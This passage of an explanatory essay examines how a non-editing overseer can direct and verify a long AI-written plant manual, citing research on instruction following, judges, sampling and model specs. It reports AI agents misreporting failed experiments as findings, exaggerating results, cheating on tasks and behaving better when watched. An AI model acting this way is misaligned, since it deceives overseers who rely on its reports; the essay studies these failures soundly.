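| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

The test itself causes part of this collapse, because Anand and Chattaraj didn't remove contradictory combinations of instructions. They list 15 pairs that no text can satisfy, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Each set of 20 leaves out only two of the 22 instructions, so it always contains some of these pairs. Even a perfect writer could follow at most 18 of the 20, and often only 16 or 17, but that limit doesn't explain scores of 60% or less.

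Most of the conflicts involve a few instructions. The instruction to use JSON conflicts with nine others, since a JSON file can't contain markdown headings or a plain closing line. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5 mini broke four of the other seven by producing valid JSON. The manager would have the same problem if they asked for every section in a fixed form with no place for a warning.

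Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite prompts by sorting the instructions by type, merging those that overlap, and noting which takes priority when two conflict. The rewritten prompt is a numbered checklist with the formatting rules last, followed by a reminder to verify every item. It can be reused for any number of later requests.

Across prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, this rewriting raised compliance by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Neither reordering the instructions nor padding the prompt to the same length helped GPT-5 mini much, so the gain came from the rewriting. In a smaller test of nine models, weaker models again tended to gain more. Claude Opus and Gemini Pro lost one or two points with 20 instructions, and GPT-5.5 gained four.

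The manager will probably use a strong model for a 60,000-word manual, so they shouldn't expect a rewritten prompt to improve compliance. A rewrite may still be worth requesting to find conflicts between instructions. The manager should then resolve those conflicts personally, because the rewriting prompt lets the model decide which instruction takes priority. Anand and Chattaraj didn't compare their rewrites with prompts that a competent person had written from the start.

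### Tests and proofs

Some instructions can be written as a program that checks the result. Programmers do this with tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. A coding agent can run the tests, see which ones fail and revise the code until they all pass.

When an automatic check catches a model's mistakes, they lead to extra attempts instead of errors in the finished text. Suppose the model keeps to the 700-word limit in a share p of its attempts. Without a check, a share 1 − p of the sections will be too long. If a program rejects every section over the limit and attempts are independent, each section takes 1/p attempts on average and none ends up too long. With p at 90%, the manual's 100 sections take about 111 attempts instead of 100, and the manager avoids ten overlong sections without counting words.

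Real attempts aren't independent, so some sections may keep failing until a person steps in. Feedback on what was wrong helps. In Wan and Chen's method, the software rejects any chapter more than 20% from its target length and gives the model the actual word count and the accepted range. The 100,000-word stories written with a running summary averaged within 1% of the target length.

A test covers only the inputs someone has chosen to try. A proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, people state a property in a precise mathematical language and then prove that the program has it. For a program P, the property might be

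for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P(x) finishes without crashing

There are about 2 to the power of 512 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. A proof covers all of them together, and another program, called a proof checker, can verify its steps.

Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties for the compiled code (the version a processor runs) of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes had to patch a library before it could complete the proof.

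The project started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs small programs that feed libraries huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make them crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs. They show that, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each program would exit normally for any input below 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

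Proof checking helps an overseer mainly because nobody has to read the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified. The overseer has to understand the stated property and trust the checker, however long the code and the proof are, whereas a longer manual takes longer to read.

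The guarantee covers only the stated property. An image-decoding library that is guaranteed not to crash could still return the wrong picture every time. Someone still has to decide which properties matter and express them correctly.

The manager can make much of the plant manual checkable in this way. Besides the word limit and the ban on supplier names, a program can check that every cross-reference leads to an existing section. If the manager has the model label each warning and step, a program can also check that the warnings come first. It could compare the order of the valves in sections 12 and 71 if the model records each procedure as a list of actions as well as in prose.

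A program can't prove that a new operator will understand section 40, because that depends on the operator. It also can't prove that the inlet valve should close first unless someone gives it a correct description of the pump. The manager could replace "understandable" with a readability score, but then the model would optimize for the score. One retrained model, optimizing for a score, made a news story less formal by filling it with "like" and "super".

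### Editing by hand

The model doesn't have to interpret a direct edit, so an editor with enough time can produce any text, including one the model could never have written. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, editing can close the producibility gap as well as the steerability gap. However, an edit lasts only until someone asks the model to rewrite the passage.

Whether editing is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the change. Let e be the time it takes to make a change by hand, d the time to describe it, c the time to check the result, and p the chance that the model gets it right. If attempts are independent, editing is quicker when

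e < (d + c) / p

Replacing "outlet" with "inlet" might take the manager 12 seconds by hand. Describing the change might take 18 seconds and checking it 12, so even with a 95% success rate the request takes about 32 seconds on average, including retries. Rewriting a 700-word section for new operators takes 42 minutes by hand at 1,000 words an hour. If the manager can describe the problem in one minute and read the new version in three, the request takes under seven minutes on average, even with a 60% success rate.

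The formula leaves out skill, since a manager may notice that a section is confusing without being able to repair it.

Few studies directly compare instructing an AI with editing its output. Asano and Bastos (2026) did so for Japanese fiction in *How Creative is AI writing?* They took the first halves of 25 stories by professional and amateur writers and gave each one four endings. One was the author's original. ChatGPT-4 wrote another from the first half alone and a third from a detailed prompt. For the fourth, the author worked with ChatGPT-4 and could edit, select or add text. In July and August 2024, 58 readers, most of them with a background in Japanese literature or creative writing, ranked the endings without knowing how each was made. Endings earned 10, 7, 4 or 1 points for first to fourth place.

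| Ending | Average total over 25 stories |
|---|---|
| Author working with ChatGPT-4 | 145.0 |
| Author's original | 139.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 with a detailed prompt | 134.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 with no further guidance | 130.7 |

The collaborative endings scored 10.4 points more than those from detailed prompts. This averages about a seventh of a place in the ranking per story across 25 stories, and was not statistically significant. Only the difference between the first and last rows of the table was clearly more than chance.

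The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of editing. In some collaborative endings ChatGPT-4 wrote most of the text and a person revised it, while in others a person wrote most of it and the model revised it. About half of the text in these endings came from the model, and people had rewritten nearly all the dialogue. The rankings also measure what readers liked, so an author could edit an ending until it was exactly as intended and still have it rank below a blander one.

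Asano and Bastos found hints of this. The authors' original endings received both the highest and the lowest scores, while the collaborative endings rarely scored very low. In two focus groups, with seven readers in all, participants called the collaborative versions polished and safe but not very original, qualities that would suit a plant manual.

Editing can also be mostly cutting. Asano and Bastos mention "The Land of Machine Memory", a story that won a national competition in China. Its author used 66 prompts to generate about 40,000 characters, then cut about 85% of them, leaving 5,900. That approach suits a short story better than a manual, where the manager needs all 100 sections.

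### How copyright law treats prompts

US copyright protects a work only if a person is its author, so the US Copyright Office has had to decide how much control prompts give users over AI output. In a January 2025 report on AI and copyright, it concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control over the output to be its authors. It reasoned that a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, while the system determines how to express them. In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times doesn't change this, because the user is still waiting to see what the system produces.

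The report illustrates this with a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image contained all of that, but the system chose the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand that wasn't in the prompt. The Office does accept that people can own the parts they write or change themselves, and it leaves open the possibility that future systems might give people enough control through prompts.

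The best-known American dispute concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Jason Allen made it with the image generator Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts and revisions, and then edited it with other software. The Copyright Office refused to register the work in 2023 because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, though it was willing to consider his own edits. He challenged the refusal in federal court in Colorado in September 2024 (*Allen v. Perlmutter*).

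The Beijing Internet Court took a different view in November 2023. A man surnamed Li had generated a picture with Stable Diffusion, and a blogger had used it without permission. The court held that Li's choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing the first results, showed enough personal judgement for the picture to qualify for copyright.

Both authorities considered roughly the same activity but disagreed about how much of the result it determined. They were judging authorship, though, which is a different question from oversight. A manager who decides the order in which every valve is operated controls what matters most for safety, but has supplied only facts and procedures, which US copyright doesn't protect. A person could also own the copyright in an edited manual without having noticed its most dangerous mistake.

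### Retraining and activation steering

People with access to a model's internals can also retrain it or use activation steering, which adjusts its internal numbers as it writes. Neither is clearly better than a good prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma 2 models from Google in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They tried to make answers express a given concept without harming anything else, and also tested the models' knowledge, mathematics and safety.

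The table shows results for the smaller model. A judge rated each quality from 0 to 2, and the numbers are changes from the model's normal answers.

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored to the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt with the concept inserted | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of retraining) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
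| A-PSR (trained activation steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean (simple activation steering) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR had the strongest effect, but its answers strayed furthest from what the user had asked. When Yang and colleagues combined all the side effects, they found that in both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt without doing more damage. The tailored prompts, written by another language model, also beat the fixed wording on every measure in the table.

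Activation steering lets its user increase the strength in small steps, while someone writing a prompt can only ask for "more". But stronger settings generally had worse side effects. The experiment used short answers from models released in 2024, so it doesn't show which method would remain most effective over 100 sections.

Retraining can change habits that ordinary prompts leave in place. Zierstek and colleagues compared first chapters by their book-writing model with those of general-purpose models on seven measures from narrative theory. Their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It ended 32.2% of its chapters with a mystery still open, compared with less than 8% for the other two. The prompts were general requests for a book, so a direct instruction to leave the mystery open might have closed much of that gap.

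Even if the plant manager had access to the model, neither method would help much with most corrections. Both change how a model tends to write, so they could help if the whole manual were too formal. To correct the mistake about the valve in section 71, someone still has to find it and either describe it to the model or fix it by hand.

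## Can an overseer tell whether a long output followed the instructions?

The plant manager can correct the valve mistake in section 71 only after finding it. The earlier estimate that one round of feedback removes 58% of the faults in a draft assumed that the manager notices 80% of them. If the manager notices only 30%, the round removes 22%, even if the model revises just as well.

As an output gets longer, finding its problems gets harder much faster than correcting them does. A request to correct what a manual says about a valve takes one sentence whether the manual has 10 sections or 100, but reading 100 sections takes ten times as long as reading 10. Neither omissions nor wrong statements stand out. Section 90 seems finished even without its emergency drill, and the model writes a wrong pressure limit as fluently as a right one.

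### How much a careful reader catches

Overseers can miss errors even when they read the whole output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in the messages, and about the same share of the omissions. In long stories, two professional novelists found only 17% of the planted contradictions.

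Suppose 3 of the manual's 100 sections are wrong, and the manager reads the whole manual with a one-in-three chance of noticing each fault. The manager has a 70% chance of noticing at least one fault, but a less than 4% chance of noticing all three.

Part of the problem is that an overseer's trust in a text can depend on where it came from rather than what it says. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. People with this bias accept wrong information from an AI and overlook problems that the AI missed. The opposite bias also exists. In experiments with German theses, evaluators preferred texts labelled as human work to identical texts labelled as AI work.

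People can review documents better when they have help finding the relevant passages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on court cases that a creditor can win because the defendant never responded. Reviewers checked whether the case files met legal requirements, such as proof that the defendant had agreed to the debt. With an AI assistant that cited its evidence, they worked 24% to 34% faster and made fewer errors. They raised fewer false findings, with no sign that they missed more. The task is close to checking a manual against a brief, except that legal requirements specify exactly what to look for, and the files weren't AI output.

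### Reading a random sample

A manager without four hours to spare might read ten sections chosen at random. If three sections are wrong, the first of them is among the 90 unread sections with probability 90/100. Given that, the second is also unread with probability 89/99, and the third with probability 88/98. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98) = 27%

To have a 90% chance, the manager would have to read 54 sections. Finding all three is much harder. The table assumes the manager notices every fault in the sections they read.

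| Sections read | Time at 240 words a minute | Chance of meeting at least one | Chance of meeting all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 minutes | 27% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 50 minutes | 49% | 0.7% |
| 54 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 91% | 15% |
| 97 | 4 hours | over 99.9% | 91% |

If the manager notices only a third of the faults, the 27% drops to about 10%.

Finding no errors in a sample is weak evidence that the manual has none. Even if 25 of the 100 sections were wrong, ten random sections would all be right about 5% of the time. Contradictions are harder to catch than isolated errors because the manager has to read both sections. A random sample of ten sections has a 0.9% chance of including both section 12 and section 71, and a sample of fifty has only a 25% chance.

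Sampling works well for faults that run through the whole text. If half the sections are too hard for new operators, the chance that ten randomly chosen sections all look fine is less than one in a thousand. So the manager can use a small sample to judge whether the manual is written at the right level, but not to approve its safety instructions.

### Choosing where to look

The manager is much more likely to find a particular fault by checking the sections where it could occur. Only ten sections should contain an emergency drill, so checking those ten will reveal that section 90 lacks one, whereas ten random sections would include section 90 only 10% of the time. If the three faulty sections all have a misplaced pressure warning, and only 20 sections involve pressure, reading 11 of those 20 gives a 93% chance of finding at least one fault. A similar chance would require reading 54 sections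 chosen at random from the whole manual. The manager could find the 20 by searching for words such as "pressure" and "valve", although the search would miss a pressure-related section that says only "loosen the flange bolts".

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how much it helps an AI reviewer to choose which lines to check. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI drafts against companies' financial statements, looking up one line at a time. With one lookup, it picked the defective line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. With three lookups it caught 48% of the defects, and with nine, enough to check every line, it caught all of them. The experiment used only 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups, and it doesn't show whether people choose as well as the model does.

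The paper also gives a way to decide how much checking is worthwhile. The reviewer was told to count a lookup as 3 minutes and an error that escaped as 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. If an escaped error again counts as 600 minutes, the manager should read a section if the chance of finding an error there exceeds 2.5/600, or 0.4%. With 3% of sections wrong and a one-third chance of noticing, the manager finds an error in 1% of sections. Reading the whole manual is therefore worth the time, even though the manager will probably miss two of the three errors.

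### What model judges approve

The manager could have a second model read the manual, which takes minutes. Harada and colleagues tested how reliable such a judge is by having GPT-4o assess responses that a program had also checked. Both assessed only whether a response had followed every instruction, not its quality.

| Instructions per response | Followed all, according to the program | Followed all, according to GPT-4o |
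|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With ten instructions, at most a third of the responses that GPT-4o approved had followed them all. Even if it approved every correct response, it also approved at least 44.4% of all responses wrongly, or 56% of the faulty ones. The equivalent figure for five instructions is 57%. The gap between the approval rate and the true success rate may therefore have widened because there were more faulty responses to approve, not because the judge became more lenient. But a response to ten instructions usually has more faults, so the judge had more chances to notice one in each faulty response it approved.

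GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges are probably better at this. The instructions were also simple enough for a program to check, so nobody needs a judge for them. A judge would be more useful for deciding whether a new operator can follow section 40, but the manager has no program for measuring how often the judge is wrong about that.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used experts for that comparison. Its benchmark has 1,966 texts, including research reports, scientific surveys and stories, averaging about 9,250 tokens. For most of the texts, a judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the same text as the experts as the better one. Some judges also received a rubric (a list of criteria), a reference such as an expert's report, or both. The table leaves out creative writing, which had no references.

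| Judge | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |

A judge that rated two texts equally got no credit if the experts preferred one, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that the judge did worse than a coin toss. But agreement of about 60% is still too low to rely on for a single document. A manager who gives the judge a detailed rubric may also get better ratings of one quality and worse ratings of another. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement with experts on the structure of surveys from 42% to 72%, but lowered its agreement on their content from 33% to 20%.

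Judges are particularly poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes missed omissions much more than they missed false statements. The study tried five kinds of remedy, including changing what the judge checked, rewording its prompt and taking several votes. These made the judge stricter or more lenient, so when it flagged more incomplete notes, it also flagged more complete ones. None made it usable for single notes, and switching to another family of models didn't fix the weakness. Physicians in Biro's experiment missed omissions and errors about equally. This suggests that the model could look for wrong statements while the manager checks for missing ones, although the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

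### Models that search for errors

AI review systems are better at finding specific errors than at giving an overall verdict. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial tools review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, because different systems tended to miss different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

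*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports similar rates for papers in astrophysics and machine learning. GPT-5.5 with a structured review procedure found 73% of general errors in astrophysics and 84% in machine learning, while Skepthical, a specialised system, found 82% and 84%. The best systems still caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. However, two smaller models trained specifically to review machine-learning papers found less than 3%, so training a model for review does not ensure that it reviews well.

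Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter because someone has to look into each one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) counted them for an AI checker run on 60 published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and researchers confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, it found 60%, ranging from 54% of those in cross-references to 67% of those in mathematics.

Those rates give a rough estimate of how well a checker would work on the manual. If it finds each of the three faulty sections 60% of the time, independently, it finds at least one in 94% of manuals and all three in 22%. The 53 false alarms in 60 papers average a little under one per paper. If a paper has 8,000 words, the manual is as long as seven or eight papers, so the checker would raise about seven false alarms. The manager would have to look at about nine flagged sections, which takes just over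 20 minutes. Nine sections picked at random would have only a 25% chance of including a faulty one.

The manager should still read a few sections that the checker did not flag. If one of those is wrong, the checker is probably missing others. The manager also has to verify each flag before passing it on, because a model will often accept a mistaken correction.

### When the model reports on its own work

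The quickest check is to ask the model that wrote the manual whether it followed the brief. Its answer can reveal a misunderstanding, for instance if it wrongly describes the readers as experienced engineers, but it is much weaker evidence that the work was done properly.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. If an employee had submitted these outputs, Epoch would have rejected or revised every one. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An overseer who read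 only its conclusions would have been misled about the models and had no reason to suspect the experiment's set-up.

Hong (2026) describes a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a colleague would accept the model's work.

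A model may also favour its own writing. If the plant manager asks the model to choose between its own section 40 and one by an experienced operator, this bias could make it pick the worse one. The evidence on this bias is mixed. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. The strength of the bias probably depends on the task, but using another company's model as the checker costs little, and that model will also have different blind spots from the writer's.

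Agents can also exaggerate their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) had agents try to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain.

A model's account of its work is more useful if the manager asks for evidence instead of assurances. The model is likely to just say yes to "Did you include all the drills?" If the manager instead asks for a table with the section number and first sentence of every drill, a missing drill in section 90 would leave a blank row. The model could invent a sentence to fill the row, but a text search would show that the sentence isn't in the manual.

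### Comparing versions

When the manager asks for a correction, ordinary software can compare the new draft with the old one and list every line that differs. If the model was supposed to change only section 90, any difference elsewhere is a side effect, and the manager can find it without rereading the other 99 sections. The comparison can't reveal a fault that is in both drafts, and it is useless if the model rewrites the whole manual, since nearly every line will differ.

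Comparing two separately written drafts can expose a model's guesses. In the valve example, if the inlet valve is the right one, a single draft is wrong 40% of the time. Two independent drafts disagree 54% of the time, which alerts the manager to the question, and agree on a wrong valve only 10% of the time. But separate drafts often share faults, as Vasileva found when models retried a failed prompt. The manager would also need each procedure as a short list of actions, because two prose drafts differ in almost every sentence.

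The most informative comparison is with finished work known to be good. In the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on freelance projects, people compare each result with a paid professional's work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional's work in 15.8% of projects. The plant manager has no finished manual to compare with, but could write or commission two or three sections to use as a standard.

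The table shows how well these checks would detect five faults in the manual. The percentages come from the sampling calculation, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Fault | Program | Separate model as judge | Ten random sections | Comparison with last draft | Model's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name in section 33 | Finds it, given a list of names | Usually finds it | 10% | Only if the name is new | Unlikely |
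| No drill in section 90 | Finds it if drills have labels | Often misses it | 10% | Only if the last draft had the drill | Only if it lists every drill |
| Wording too hard in every section | Rough score only | Probably finds it | Nearly certain | Misses it | Unlikely |
| Different valve order in sections 12 and 71 | Finds it if procedures are also lists | Sometimes finds it | 1% | Only if one section changed | Unlikely |
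| Same wrong pressure limit throughout | Only with the right value | Only with the right value | Only if the reader knows the value | Misses it | Only if it states the limit and the reader knows the value |

The wrong pressure limit is the most dangerous of the five errors because the manual is consistent and may follow the brief perfectly. A manager who doesn't know the right value won't find the error by reading more. Someone has to check the limit against the pump's specification, which takes a minute once they think to do it.

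## What can an overseer who only gives instructions still control?

The plant manager is responsible for the pressure limit in the manual, whether or not they can tell that it is wrong. A pessimist could argue from the evidence so far that this responsibility comes with little real control:

1. Instructions determine only part of a long artifact.
2. The model's own tendencies determine most of the rest.
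3. Feedback corrects mistakes unreliably.
4. Nobody checks much of the result.

If all of this is true, the manager can set the manual's general direction and can veto it, but doesn't control its details.

### How well the premises hold

The counting argument supports the claim about instructions, since the brief contains about 1% of the manual's information. But most of the manual's information is word choice, and the important number is how many choices that could injure someone remain open. Attachments can settle far more of those choices than the brief itself. If the pump specification gives the valve order, one sentence telling the model to follow the specification settles the order for every pump in the document.

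The model's tendencies may also be good. If it puts the lockout steps in the right order because nearly every manual it learned from does so, the manager gets the right text without asking. But the manager controls the order only if the manual would have changed had the manager wanted a different order. This distinction matters when the plant has an unusual pump, or when the developer replaces the model with a version with different tendencies.

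The premise about feedback is now the weakest. Much of the evidence for it comes from agents that rewrote a whole report after every comment, but the best agent handled most small, well-defined requests in Microsoft Word without damaging anything else. The manager can therefore get a mistake about one valve corrected fairly reliably, but a comment such as "this is too hard for new operators" still has unpredictable results.

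Programs and second models can check far more text than a person can read, but only against a standard that someone has supplied.

A dangerous error survives only if the choice was open, the model chose badly, and nobody found and fixed the mistake. Let N be the number of choices that could injure someone, u the share that the brief and attachments leave open, w the share of those that the model gets wrong, and r the chance that the manager finds an error and gets it corrected. If the model follows everything it has been told, the expected number of surviving errors is

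N × u × w × (1 − r)

Suppose there are 400 such choices, a quarter of them are open, 3% of the open ones are wrong, and r is 30%. About two errors survive. Doubling r to 60% takes hours of reading or a good checker, and still leaves 1.2 errors on average. Attaching documents that reduce the open share to 5%, with r still at 30%, leaves 0.4. The manager can therefore control many of the dangerous details by identifying them in advance, though the pessimist is right that most details remain outside the manager's control.

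### Directing people in words

The main reply to the pessimist is that people in charge have always worked by telling others what to do. Ministers seldom draft their own regulations, generals don't drive the tanks, and clients who commission houses don't lay the bricks, yet ministries, armies and building firms still function.

Economists study such arrangements in principal-agent theory. A principal, such as the client, relies on an agent, such as the builder, whose interests and knowledge differ from the principal's. (Here "agent" means anyone who acts for someone else, not only AI software.) Ideally, they would sign a complete contract fixing what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why such contracts are routinely impossible. People can't foresee every circumstance, drafting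 takes effort, and a court can't enforce a term about something nobody can verify. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions, the numerical goals that developers use to train AI systems, but a brief has the same kind of gaps. In one example, a robot earns rewards only for moving boxes across a room, so it knocks over a vase in its path. A person paid only to move boxes would walk around the vase. She would read an unwritten term into the agreement because she knows that other people would disapprove, that she might have to pay for the vase or lose future work, and that she would feel guilty.

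Language models know some of the norms that people rely on to fill gaps in instructions. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated learning a community's norms as an open research problem, and language models have since learned many such norms from text. But a model can't have learned norms that nobody wrote down, such as one plant's habit of leaving the drain valve to the night shift.

Courts and reputation affect the companies involved more than the model. A court can make the plant's owner, and perhaps the model's developer, pay for an accident. That gives people at both companies a reason to be careful, but the model has no money to lose. Customers can stop using a model that writes bad manuals, but only if they notice the faults, and any improvement comes in a later version. Unlike a builder who remembers a client's complaint about the last job, a model in a new session has only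 the information in its context.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expected outside penalties to be hard to transfer to AI, and saw more promise in an AI counterpart to guilt. Developers could train a system to score an action lower if it predicts that people would judge the action wrongful. Training on human ratings already does something similar, though raters can only mark down the faults they notice.

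The comparison with ministers also leaves out the people who work for them. A minister who never edits a draft has lawyers who do, and a client who commissions a building can send a surveyor to the site. The success of human institutions is therefore a good argument for directing models in words, but a weaker one if nobody in the organisation can open the file and change it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise two older results that apply closely to the manager. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to decide in practice. The manager has formal authority over all 100 sections, but real authority only over matters they understand well enough to judge. Holmström and Milgrom showed that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure, so it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary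 than to tie their pay to test scores. Similarly, if a program rejects every section over 700 words, some sections may lose an explanation that new operators need, much as models skipped necessary steps when told to write shorter proofs.

### Who decides when the brief doesn't

Economists who study incomplete contracts also ask who should decide what a contract leaves open. They usually favor the party whose decisions have the greater effect on the result, counting only decisions that no contract can specify. AI companies have begun to give their own answers in public documents about how models should behave.

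OpenAI relies heavily on the model's judgment. Its October 2026 post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

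The new Model Spec rejects two extremes, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment" for theirs. If the brief doesn't give the order of the valves, a literal model might pick an order and carry on, while a presumptuous one might redesign the plant's shutdown routine. Under the Spec, a model should look for other evidence of what the manager wants, and ask if that is still unclear.

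Good judgment is especially useful in a long artifact, because the manager can't write instructions for 400 separate choices, but a model can use judgment in every one. The model still can't work out what pressure the plant's old pipes will bear if nobody has told it.

A written specification also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. An earlier audit, *SpecEval* (2025), compared 16 models with their developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. OpenAI also now lets users override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though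 it should make little difference to a manager who never overrides the principle.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in draft in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that a version of it is meant to guide development from 2027.

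A model that leaves a gap when it can't find a fact is very useful to an overseer who can't edit. If it leaves a pressure limit blank in section 40, the overseer will probably notice, but they probably won't notice if it makes up a plausible number. If the model also accepts shutdown, the overseer can still stop the work when instructions fail.

But ranking human control first doesn't settle what a model should write when no human has made a decision. If the model asked about each of 100 open choices, and each answer took two minutes, the manager would spend more than three hours answering questions, almost as long as it takes to read the manual. There is also no evidence yet of how well the code works, since Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it.

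The two companies' positions overlap more than their emphasis suggests. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's Spec also requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company's models follow a chain of command instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own initiative.

For the plant manual, the economists' rule suggests letting the model choose the wording, since it is probably better at writing clearly. The model should ask about anything that depends on the pipes, because only the people at the plant can look at them. One sentence in the brief covers much of this: "If a figure isn't in the attached documents, leave it blank and mark the place."

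### Models that can't and models that won't

Most of the benchmarks in the earlier sections test models that are trying to comply. A model that follows 19 of 20 instructions in such a test has probably lost track of the one it missed. But a model may also be able to do the work and still do something else, for instance because a shortcut is enough to pass the check. If a manual is missing the drill required in section 90, an overseer can't tell from the manual which of these happened.

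An overseer needs different evidence depending on whether a model is unable or unwilling to follow an instruction. A model that can't keep count of its sections will fail at about the same rate whether or not anyone is watching, so a test on similar tasks predicts how it will do at work. A model that cuts corners may behave better when it expects a check, so a test can make it look more reliable than it is. Greater capability also tends to reduce failures of the first kind, but doesn't by itself make a model more willing.

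The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

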